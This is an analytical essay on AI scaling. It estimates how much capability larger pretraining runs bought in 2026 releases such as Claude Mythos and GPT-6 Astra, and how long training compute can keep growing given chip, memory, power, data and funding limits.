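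In July 2026 Musk said that Grok 4.6 would have 2 trillion parameters, up from 1.5 trillion in Grok 4.5, and that the larger model was better in every respect while running nearly as fast (IT之家, *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练*, 2026). By November xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was the largest AI data centre in the world, with computing power that Epoch AI estimates is equal to that of 1.11 million Nvidia H100 chips (cited in *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate*, 2026).

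That lead in hardware has not yet produced the best model. On 10 November Musk said that Grok 4.8, which had finished pretraining and was going through reinforcement learning, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) also reports that he predicted, without offering test results, that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Outsiders don't know what share of Colossus 2 was used for any one model, so xAI's position is better evidence about the company than about the returns to a larger training run.

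Meta recovered faster. Eight months after Marcus counted its effort as a failure, it had a model close to the leaders. Its Muse Wonder model scored nine points below the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, on the index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). It scored one point above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, Muse Wonder ranked fourth in the week to 22 November 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Meta also released Muse Ember, a cheap model for repetitive tasks, at $0.10 per million input tokens. Meta may have improved through better methods, more compute or both.

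### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. The company has not published the model's training compute, so some analysts estimate it from the hardware that a company of Anthropic's size would have had in late 2025. If Anthropic used the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips, each able to do 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and kept them 40% busy for three months, the run would have used about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 60 times GPT-4's total. This is an estimate of what such a cluster could have done, and the actual run may have been smaller.

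Analysts who see Mythos as proof that larger pretraining still improves models compare it with the models that came before it. They believe that Anthropic built Claude Opus 4 through Opus 4.6 on a single pretrained model, adding more RL each time, and that Mythos was the first to use a much larger one. Anthropic's own chart of ECI scores, which uses a different set of benchmarks from Epoch AI's, appears to show a gain of about 12 points in the eight and a half months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. Mythos added about 8 more points two months later, a gain that would have taken almost six months at the earlier pace.

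This is the best public evidence for larger pretraining since GPT-4, but it has several weaknesses. The shared base is a guess, and analysts estimated the scores by measuring pixels on a chart. Anthropic chooses when to announce a model, so two months between announcements need not mean two months of work. Mythos also had RL training and newer data, and either could account for part of the gain. One forecaster judged that Mythos was worth about eight months of progress and said he would have guessed six or seven beforehand. He had not written that guess down, but if he remembers it correctly, Mythos was roughly what a believer in scaling should have expected.

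### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has been more open about the hardware behind GPT-6 Astra. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research, said OpenAI had used more than 100,000 GPUs for pretraining at its Stargate site in Texas, the first time it had done so. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, calls it OpenAI's largest training project to date.

Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training took 90 to 120 days. With 100,000 GPUs at $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost between $500 million and $1 billion. If each chip could do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, as Nvidia's GB200 generation can, and ran at 40% of that speed for 105 days, the run used roughly 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 45 times GPT-4's total. Josh You had expected the first pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027, so if these estimates are right, both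 Anthropic and OpenAI reached roughly that scale early.

Patel's *ChatGPT Astra Explained* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap". Its ECI score supports him if Astra is compared with GPT-5 from a year earlier, which it beats by 16 to 19 points depending on the edition of the index. Astra was also faster at operating a computer than GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on one test Astra had a success rate of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for Sol.

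Early users were enthusiastic. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a review by a newsletter for AI engineers, describes using more than 20 billion tokens on practical projects and concludes that Astra can do an AI engineer's job for less than $6 an hour. That figure is for one agent working alone, producing 33 output tokens a second at $50 per million, and the reviewers warn that running many agents at once costs far more. OpenAI gave them early access with generous usage limits.

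Others were less enthusiastic. Martindale (2026), in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, found Astra capable but with many of the usual weaknesses, and argued that cost and access matter more for how widely people use a model. Infobae lists four tests on which Claude Fable 5.1 beat Astra, including tests of software repair and formal mathematical proof. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence had arrived and called for 400,000 GPUs next, though TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* points out that he sells GPUs.

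Astra shows that a company can carry out a very large pretraining run and get a leading model from it, which was in doubt after GPT-4.5. It is less clear how much the larger run added, because OpenAI credits Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and has released no version that would separate their effects.

### The flagships of November 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagships within ten days in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for the versions they replaced, and Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 until the end of November and $4 after that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises better results with fewer output tokens. Falling prices and version numbers like 5.2 and 6.2 suggest updates to existing models rather than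 new generations.

The scores still rose quickly. On 1 November, the research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. The best model that day, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3%, Fable 5.2 16.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9% (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). If every task counts equally, Astra's lead over Fable is about six tasks, which could easily be luck. Its lead over Opus 5.5 is about fifteen tasks, which is harder to attribute to luck.

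Users noticed much less improvement. In the Arena rankings published in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Fable 5.2 scored 1503, the same as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, while Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527. Under the usual Elo formula, a 24-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, so people only slightly preferred the top model to one that was nine months old. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with more safeguards. If the analysts are right that Mythos came from a much larger pretraining run, people voting on everyday questions saw almost no benefit from it.

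Kan and colleagues argue that most people don't give models problems hard enough to show the difference, and that votes measure how pleasant a model is to work with. Their explanation fits the GDPx results and the complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers described unproductive loops, confusing answers and tasks abandoned too soon. OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements. Kan and colleagues blame these faults on very heavy RL combined with poor example data. But they also make and promote the benchmark they prefer to users' votes, and a buyer with ordinary tasks has good reason to trust the votes.

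### Which releases test pretraining

A release is a good test of pretraining if the developer greatly increased pretraining compute, changed little else, and had an earlier model of its own to compare with. No release since GPT-4 meets all three conditions. The compute figures for Mythos and Astra in the table come from the rough calculations above.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | What else changed | Value as a test of pretraining |
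|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | About 2 × 10²⁶ | Newer data and methods, but no training to reason | Good |
| Grok 3 | About 3 × 10²⁶ | xAI caught up on methods | Fair, and probably flatters scale |
| GPT-5 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Much more RL | None |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | A large RL stage | Poor |
| Claude Mythos | Undisclosed, perhaps 10²⁷ | Newer data and more RL | Fair, if earlier models shared a base |
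| GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed, perhaps 9 × 10²⁶ | RL and alignment methods | Poor |
| Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Undisclosed | Efficiency | None, if they are updates |

GPT-4.5 is the clearest test of what a larger base model adds by itself, because OpenAI did not train it to reason. It improved a good deal on GPT-4o, particularly in factual knowledge, but less than OpenAI had hoped. Mythos suggests larger gains from scale. The two results are compatible if a larger base model helps much more once a developer adds RL, which may draw out abilities that the base model has but rarely uses. Nobody outside the companies can check this, since OpenAI never released a version of GPT-4.5 trained to reason.

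### What small steps can show

In 2025, critics of scaling argued that models with about ten times GPT-4's compute had not impressed enough people to justify spending ten times more again. Supporters replied that developers had been increasing compute gradually, so each new model had only three to five times as much as its predecessor. Scaling laws use a logarithmic scale, on which a three- to fivefold increase is only a quarter to a third as large as a hundredfold one, so they predict only a small improvement.

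One weak release is only limited evidence against scaling. Suppose that a hundredfold increase in compute adds 12 ECI points, and that equal multiples of compute add equal numbers of points. A 3.2-fold increase then adds 3 points, because four such increases make a hundredfold. Suppose also that unrelated factors, such as data quality and tuning, typically move each release's score up or down by 3 points. About one in six releases with 3.2 times the compute would then show no gain, even if scaling worked perfectly.

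Four such releases in a row would be much stronger evidence. The expected gain over the four is 12 points, while the random variation only doubles, to 6, because some of the ups and downs cancel out. A total gain of zero or less would happen only about 2% of the time. Each further weak release makes the small-step reply less plausible, so supporters can't use it indefinitely.

The calculation assumes that the disappointments have independent causes, but those of late 2024 probably did not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all ran into trouble within months of one another, when the whole industry was short of new high-quality text. Three disappointments with a shared cause provide little more evidence than one. The steps also have to follow one another within a single company, so a weak Meta model and a weak xAI model don't count as a series.

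GPT-4.5's modest improvement is harder to excuse by saying that the increase in scale was small. The tenfold increase was half of a hundredfold step on a logarithmic scale, but it was about the same size as the increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and Bloomberg's sources judged the improvement to be smaller. Supporters can fairly answer that OpenAI had made its existing models much better since GPT-4's release, so GPT-4.5 had stronger models to beat. That explains some of the disappointment, but it also means that part of the benefit of scale was available for less money.

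By late 2026, the releases since GPT-4 no longer look like a series of weak improvements. Mythos and Astra were strong models that may have used about 50 times GPT-4's compute, so sceptics of scaling now have to argue that most of the gains came from RL and better methods. That is possible, since both companies changed their methods, but it is a weaker position than the one sceptics held after GPT-4.5.

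Outsiders also see a selective record. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, which reportedly gained too little for its size, and companies rarely publish results from disappointing runs. Public releases therefore probably make scaling look more reliable than it is. The companies have seen the unpublished results and are still paying for larger runs, which counts in favour of scaling, although they could also be doing so because they fear falling behind a competitor.

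## How much capability does ten times more training compute buy?

Ten times more training compute roughly doubles a model's odds of answering an exam question correctly, according to the best public estimate. That raises a score of 50% to 69%, or 90% to 95%. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a tenfold increase probably adds 5 to 15 points. The range is wide because compute and methods have improved together, and researchers disagree about how much each has contributed.

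### The MMLU-Pro curve

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) gives the lowest estimate, a gain of one to two percentage points per tenfold increase in training compute. Shukla plotted models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions, against their training compute, then drew an S-shaped curve through two of the models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. The curve reaches 90% at 10²⁵ FLOP. Its slope there is about 12 points per tenfold increase, falling to 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than 1 point beyond 10²⁷. The estimate of one to two points therefore fits the step from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, which is roughly the step that the largest developers took in 2026.

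The curve is poorly supported. Two points can't test a curve's shape, and Anthropic has never published the training compute of Claude 4.1. Shukla also applied an exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla work to compute, but they had fitted it to model size. Their exponent for compute is about 0.15. He puts the ceiling near 95%, but the gains he lists would add about 9 points to 90%, taking a model to 99%.

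A better curve would still flatten near 100%, as scores on a saturated benchmark do. Odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, have no upper limit. An accuracy of 50% means odds of 1, and 90% means odds of 9. The table shows a model whose odds rise by a factor of 2.2 with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Training compute | Odds of a right answer | Accuracy | Error rate | Points gained |
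|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | |
| 10 | 2.2 | 68.8% | 31.2% | 18.8 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 82.9% | 17.1% | 14.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 91.4% | 8.6% | 8.5 |
| 10,000 | 23.4 | 95.9% | 4.1% | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | 51.5 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 2.2 |

The model in the last row makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the one above it, and the odds of a correct answer improved as much as they did in the first step. Looking only at the last column would make it seem that scaling had almost stopped working.

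The factor of 2.2 comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After allowing for release period and developer, a tenfold increase in training compute added 0.79 to a model's log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. Shukla's curve implies a larger improvement near the top of the scale, where each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error rate about 3.6-fold. His gains in percentage points also shrink 3.6-fold with each step, which is why progress appears to hit a wall.

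There is also evidence of diminishing returns that changing the performance scale can't remove. When Mertens and colleagues split major developers' models into two halves by compute, a tenfold increase multiplied the odds by about 3 in the smaller half but only 1.6 in the larger half. At 1.6, a model that scores 90% would reach 93.5%, rather than the 95% implied by the headline estimate. Each half has only 61 models, and the compute figures for the biggest proprietary models are outside guesses, whose errors would make the link between compute and performance look weaker than it is. Still, the true return at the frontier could well be lower than the headline estimate.

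### Steady gains at exponential cost

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues more broadly in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that progress from scaling resembles brute force, where a program improves only by trying ever more possibilities. He starts from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rises in a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so every equal gain needs several times more compute than the last. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were obvious leaps, but each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before it, and Ord argues that people in any other field would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

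He also warns that the well-known 2020 charts make a very shallow slope look steep, because their axes span many orders of magnitude of compute but only about half an order of magnitude of loss.

Ord's arithmetic is correct, and changing the units wouldn't make the next training run cheaper, but it does affect how poor the return looks. He counts a fall in loss from 6 to 3 as a doubling of accuracy that required a million times more compute. In terms of perplexity, the same fall takes a model from choosing among about 400 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 20. Units also affect how progress in METR's time horizons looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of those horizons to get a roughly straight line, so the horizons themselves have been growing exponentially.

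The disagreement is therefore mostly about what customers pay for. Ord's pessimism is justified if they pay for correct answers to exam questions, but if they pay for longer pieces of finished work, value can grow rapidly even while benchmark scores rise in a straight line. Ord himself writes that financial returns might grow much faster than test scores, and that developers who expected this had a good reason to keep spending while their budgets had room to grow.

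### The coding projection that users had already beaten

In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) used OpenAI's measurements to estimate how performance improves with training cost. OpenAI had tested models of different sizes on 23 programming problems and fitted a power law to the results. Assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, Lohn calculated that a $10 million model would write a working program 64% of the time, a $100 million model 74%, and a trillion-dollar model just over 91%. The summary from CSET, his centre at Georgetown, gives about 80% for a billion-dollar model.

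Lohn reported that the record on the benchmark was already 94.4%. Developers had reached it by adapting GPT-4 for programming, without a larger training run. He estimated that matching it by scaling alone would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. The comparison is uneven, because the record covered the whole benchmark and his projection covered only 23 of its problems. But unadapted GPT-4 scored 67% on the whole benchmark, so adapting the model added about 27 points.

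Letting a model try a task several times is one of the simplest ways to get better results from it. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) models the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, which follows a different curve from the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 64% chance, at least one of three would succeed 95% of the time, which is better than one attempt by Lohn's trillion-dollar model. Real gains would be smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, and the user needs a way to tell which attempt worked.

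Retrying with a smaller model is also cheap compared with running a larger one. Lohn estimates that a model's running cost grows with roughly the square root of its training cost if the developer follows the Chinchilla rule. A model trained with ten times more compute would then cost about 3.2 times as much per answer, so three attempts by the smaller model would cost about the same as one by the larger. For programming problems with automatic tests, the smaller model is better value.

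Larger models have the advantage on long jobs where nobody checks each step. Suppose a job has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right at the rates in the table above. At 82.9% per step, it finishes the job 2% of the time. The next three tenfold increases in compute add only 8.5, 4.5 and 2.2 points to per-step accuracy, but they raise the completion rate to 17%, then 43%, then 68%.

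This is the strongest reply to Shukla's curve, though the calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never notices and fixes its own mistakes. Lohn is cautious about claims that abilities "emerge" suddenly with scale. In his example of multiplication, a model gets credit only if every digit is right, so steady improvement on each digit looks like a sudden jump in the score. For researchers studying how models learn, the jump is an artefact of the scoring, but it still matters to someone who needs the correct answer, because an answer with one wrong digit is useless to them.

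### Small models that beat larger ones

Sara Hooker, who formerly led research at Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between compute and performance has become unreliable. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, from Hooker's former lab at Cohere, outperforms BLOOM 176B. She plotted two years of entries to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and found that small models regularly overtook large ones. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, she describes the link between scale and performance on actual tasks as "murky or inconsistent". She credits most of the progress to techniques that use little training compute, such as fine-tuning a model to follow instructions.

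Her examples compare parameter counts, which overstates the savings in compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, training Llama 3 8B took about a fifth of Falcon's compute, although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. It also took nearly twice as much compute as training BLOOM. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, training small models on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends lets training compute grow while model size stays the same, as happened between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B.

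Even so, beating Falcon with a fifth of its compute is a large improvement, and Meta did it only about seven months after Falcon's release. Mertens and colleagues, who drew most of their data from the same leaderboard, found that Hooker is right about models below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over their sample period.

At the frontier, they found the opposite, attributing 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute. Their leading example is the rise from Llama 2 70B's score of 30% to GPT-4.5's 85%. However, they put GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 20 times the estimate of 2 × 10²⁶ used earlier. With the lower figure and the same slope, compute would still explain about three-quarters of the rise. They also left out reasoning models, so their result covers a period when developers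 relied more heavily on pretraining than they do now.

Many small models also get their ability from larger ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its parent's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Among the major developers in Mertens and colleagues' sample, the smallest model to pass 15% was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, made by cutting down and distilling a larger model. Their compute figure for Minitron excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

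Distillation doesn't transfer everything. Stanford researchers trained a small model called Alpaca on a few hundred dollars' worth of ChatGPT's outputs and reported that it performed about as well as ChatGPT. Others then showed that it had copied ChatGPT's style much more than its knowledge, as Lohn recounts, although later methods narrowed the gap. If distillation explains most of Hooker's examples, small models will keep improving only while someone trains larger ones to distill. Fine-tuning and cleaner data don't depend on a larger model in the same way, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

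### Separating compute from better methods

The eight-month halving time that Raffel cites comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls 2.8-fold a year. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold.

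Several later estimates fall close to the middle of that range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of about fourfold a year and an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues of about threefold, based on the falling price of running open models. Mertens and colleagues estimated a 7.5-fold improvement between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. All of that improvement came between the first and second of their three periods, so the pace may have been uneven.

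Other estimates are much higher. Ho's best guess in 2026 was tenfold a year once RL and other training after pretraining are included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He found published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked how quickly later models matched a given score with less compute. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a few inefficient models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods, so any efficient model that matched them looked like a breakthrough.

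I find the lower estimates more convincing for pretraining and the higher ones plausible once RL is included. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on some benchmarks reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, which estimates from before 2024 could not have captured.

The split also depends on what counts as a method, since Ho argues that most of the measured progress may come from better training data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make the newer design about a million times more efficient, yet their algorithms are not very different. Published estimates of software's share of progress vary accordingly, and *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* lists figures from 5% to about 50%.

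The benefit of a better algorithm can also depend on scale. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that in those experiments the Transformer was about 6 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times at 10¹⁷. MIT FutureTech concluded that innovations whose benefits grow with compute account for most of the efficiency gains in pretraining over the past decade. These results suggest that Ord is wrong to argue that better algorithms divide the cost of progress by a constant and leave the shape of the curve unchanged. A developer would have gained little from inventing the Transformer without scaling it up, and would have wasted much of its compute by scaling up the LSTM instead.

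The researchers extrapolated this result to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that stopped at about 10¹⁸. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when built from small models.

### A rough estimate in ECI points

GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra give a way to compare these estimates. Astra came out just under three and a half years after GPT-4, scored about 40 ECI points higher (166 against 126) and may have used 45 times as much training compute. If methods improved threefold a year, that had the same effect as another 45-fold increase in compute. The combined gain would then equal about 2,000 times GPT-4's compute, or 3.3 tenfold increases, which works out to about 12 points per tenfold increase. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress.

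| Algorithmic progress per year | What it was worth from GPT-4 to Astra | Compute's share of the gain | ECI points per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 11-fold | 61% | 15 |
| 3-fold | 45-fold | 50% | 12 |
| 10-fold | About 3,000-fold | 32% | 8 |
| 50-fold | About 800,000-fold | 22% | 5 |

The calculation assumes that equal multiples of compute add equal numbers of points, and that a better method gives the same benefit at every scale. MIT FutureTech disputes the second assumption. Halving the estimate of Astra's compute would only raise the 12 points to 13. A bigger weakness is that Astra also uses more compute per answer than GPT-4 did, so some of the 40 points come from inference rather than training.

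By this estimate, a tenfold increase in training compute is enough by itself to pass the ten-point threshold for a clear advance if methods improve threefold a year, but not if they improve tenfold a year. Frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. A developer that kept its compute fixed for those 17 months and only improved its methods would still gain 8 points at the threefold rate and 11 at the tenfold rate. This assumes that the new methods work as well at the old scale, which was not true of the Transformer.

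## How long can training compute keep growing?

Training compute for the largest models can probably keep growing about fourfold a year until 2028 or 2029, then about twofold a year. New pretraining data is likely to run short first, perhaps in 2027. Chip supply, electricity and money are more likely to slow growth towards the end of the decade. These dates could easily be wrong by a year or two, because they come from outside analysts who have to guess how much hardware each developer will have.

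In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined four possible limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data, and the "latency wall", a minimum running time set by unavoidable delays in the computation. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder reported that this would be 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, and that power and chip production were the biggest obstacles. A 10,000-fold increase between 2023 and 2030 is 3.7-fold a year, slower than the fivefold yearly growth since 2020. If fivefold growth continued, the largest run of 2030 would use about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure.

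### Chips

A developer can increase its compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute. If both companies' compute grew fourfold a year and the world's stock kept tripling, their combined share would rise by a third each year, from 20% to about 40% by mid-2028 and over 80% by the end of 2030. Their growth would then have to slow to the pace of world production.

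Chip supply should start to limit the growth of training compute between 2028 and 2030. Epoch AI calls its estimates tentative, partly because nobody knows how many chips are still waiting to be installed. Google, Meta and xAI also want more chips, which could make this happen sooner.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning the compute and using it. Buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, upgrading a chip factory about two years, and building a new one four to five. OpenAI's spending trend at the time pointed to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

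The delay could be much shorter, since xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Spending hasn't slowed yet. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's figure, whereas the essay extrapolated from growth of 2.2-fold a year. Training runs can also grow faster than a company's total compute for a while. OpenAI used only a small part of its research compute for final runs in 2024, so it could shift more chips to them, though that would leave fewer for experiments.

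### Memory

Memory limits the size of model that a developer can serve at a useful speed. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from their attached memory. A model too large for one rack of chips has to be spread over several, and each token passes through the racks in turn, so using more racks makes answers slower.

Vladimir Nesov, an outside analyst, has estimated the resulting limit for each generation of hardware at a target speed of about 80 tokens a second. With Nvidia's GB200, that speed allows a chain of two racks, each with 14 terabytes of memory. He assumes that half of the memory holds parameters, so at half a byte per parameter, two racks can hold about 28 trillion.

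Nesov estimates that the servers available in 2024 could hold models of only about 1.3 trillion parameters, while a well-proportioned model using that year's largest compute budgets would have had 4.2 trillion. By his estimate, memory no longer holds back the largest models. He expects the memory limit to reach 83 trillion parameters in 2027 and 442 trillion in 2028, more than training budgets would call for. The 2028 figure depends on Nvidia delivering a new type of rack, Kyber, on time. If it doesn't, developers would have to keep their models near 83 trillion parameters, about a third of the size he projects budgets would call for that year.

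### Electricity

In April 2025, Epoch AI estimated that if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that Epoch AI considered power the most likely constraint, because companies could probably obtain the chips and the money.

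OpenAI's data centres had a combined capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, and Meta expects to finish its Hyperion data centre, with a capacity of more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030.

Because of these lead times, companies have already started many of the projects that will supply power in 2028, so estimates up to that year are fairly firm, while those for 2030 and beyond are much less so. A developer can train a model across several data centres instead of finding all the power in one place, though that makes the engineering harder. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still considers it feasible for energy use and the other main inputs to keep growing on trend until 2030, but lists a shortage of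 energy or chips among the most credible reasons they might not.

### Training data

Under the Chinchilla rule, a fivefold increase in compute calls for about 2.2 times as much data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training datasets are growing about 2.5-fold a year, so developers have kept up so far.

Nesov assumes that at most 200 trillion tokens of unique pretraining data exist, perhaps half of them text. He also assumes that models will become sparser, using a smaller fraction of their parameters for each token. Only these active parameters count towards training compute. A sparser model gets more from the same compute but needs more data for each active parameter. From published experiments, he infers that the best ratio for a model that uses one in thirty of its parameters is 240 tokens per active parameter.

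He projects a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 2028. At six operations per active parameter per token and 240 tokens per active parameter, compute is 1,440 times the square of the number of active parameters. The model should therefore have about 3.7 trillion active parameters and train on about 900 trillion tokens, or 4.5 times as many as he thinks exist.

Developers can still use the compute by repeating data and making the model larger than ideal. Nesov splits the shortfall equally between the two. The 2028 shortfall is 4.5 times, and its square root is about 2.1, so the model would go through all the data 2.1 times and have 2.1 times the ideal number of active parameters, about 7.9 trillion. Total compute stays the same, but each unit of compute improves the model less. In 2031, with a shortfall of 15 times, both factors would be 3.9. He thinks the equal split is plausible for up to four or five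 passes through the data, so the 2031 run would be near that limit.

His data estimate is the least certain of his figures, because developers don't disclose how much video, code and user data they hold. But the date would change much only if the estimate were far too low. With 200 trillion tokens, data would run short in 2027, when the largest run would need about 350 trillion, and with 800 trillion it would run short in 2028.

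### Money

The *International AI Safety Report* expects the next generation of training runs to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion each. Large technology companies can afford that. The chips and data centres that make such runs possible cost more. In 2026 the industry was spending on them at a rate approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

Once the leading developers have absorbed most of the world's spare compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require capital expenditure to more than double every year, even with better chips, from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. *Slowdown After 2028*, an earlier essay by Nesov, argues that funding can't support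 the current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. Without one, he estimated, repeating this decade's increase in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

Money is the limit whose timing is least certain, since it depends on future revenue and on investors' willingness to wait for it. Reaching that limit wouldn't stop growth at once, because a company that spends the same amount every year still adds chips to those it already has, and the newer ones are better.

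### Nesov's projection to 2031

Nesov combines these limits into a forecast of the largest pretraining run each year. He assumes each run lasts three months and the chips work at 40% of their peak speed, using low-precision arithmetic. He also assumes a leading developer will control about 10 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2027 and 40 at the end of 2030, and will use between a quarter and a third of it to pretrain its largest model. No developer has confirmed any of these figures.

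| Model year | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Power used by the run | Growth over the previous year | Data needed, as a multiple of unique data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 0.3 GW | 2.2-fold | 0.8 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1 GW | 4.6-fold | 1.75 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3 GW | 3.3-fold | 4.5 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 5 GW | 4-fold | 8.5 |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 GW | 1.3-fold | 10 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 11 GW | 2.2-fold | 15 |

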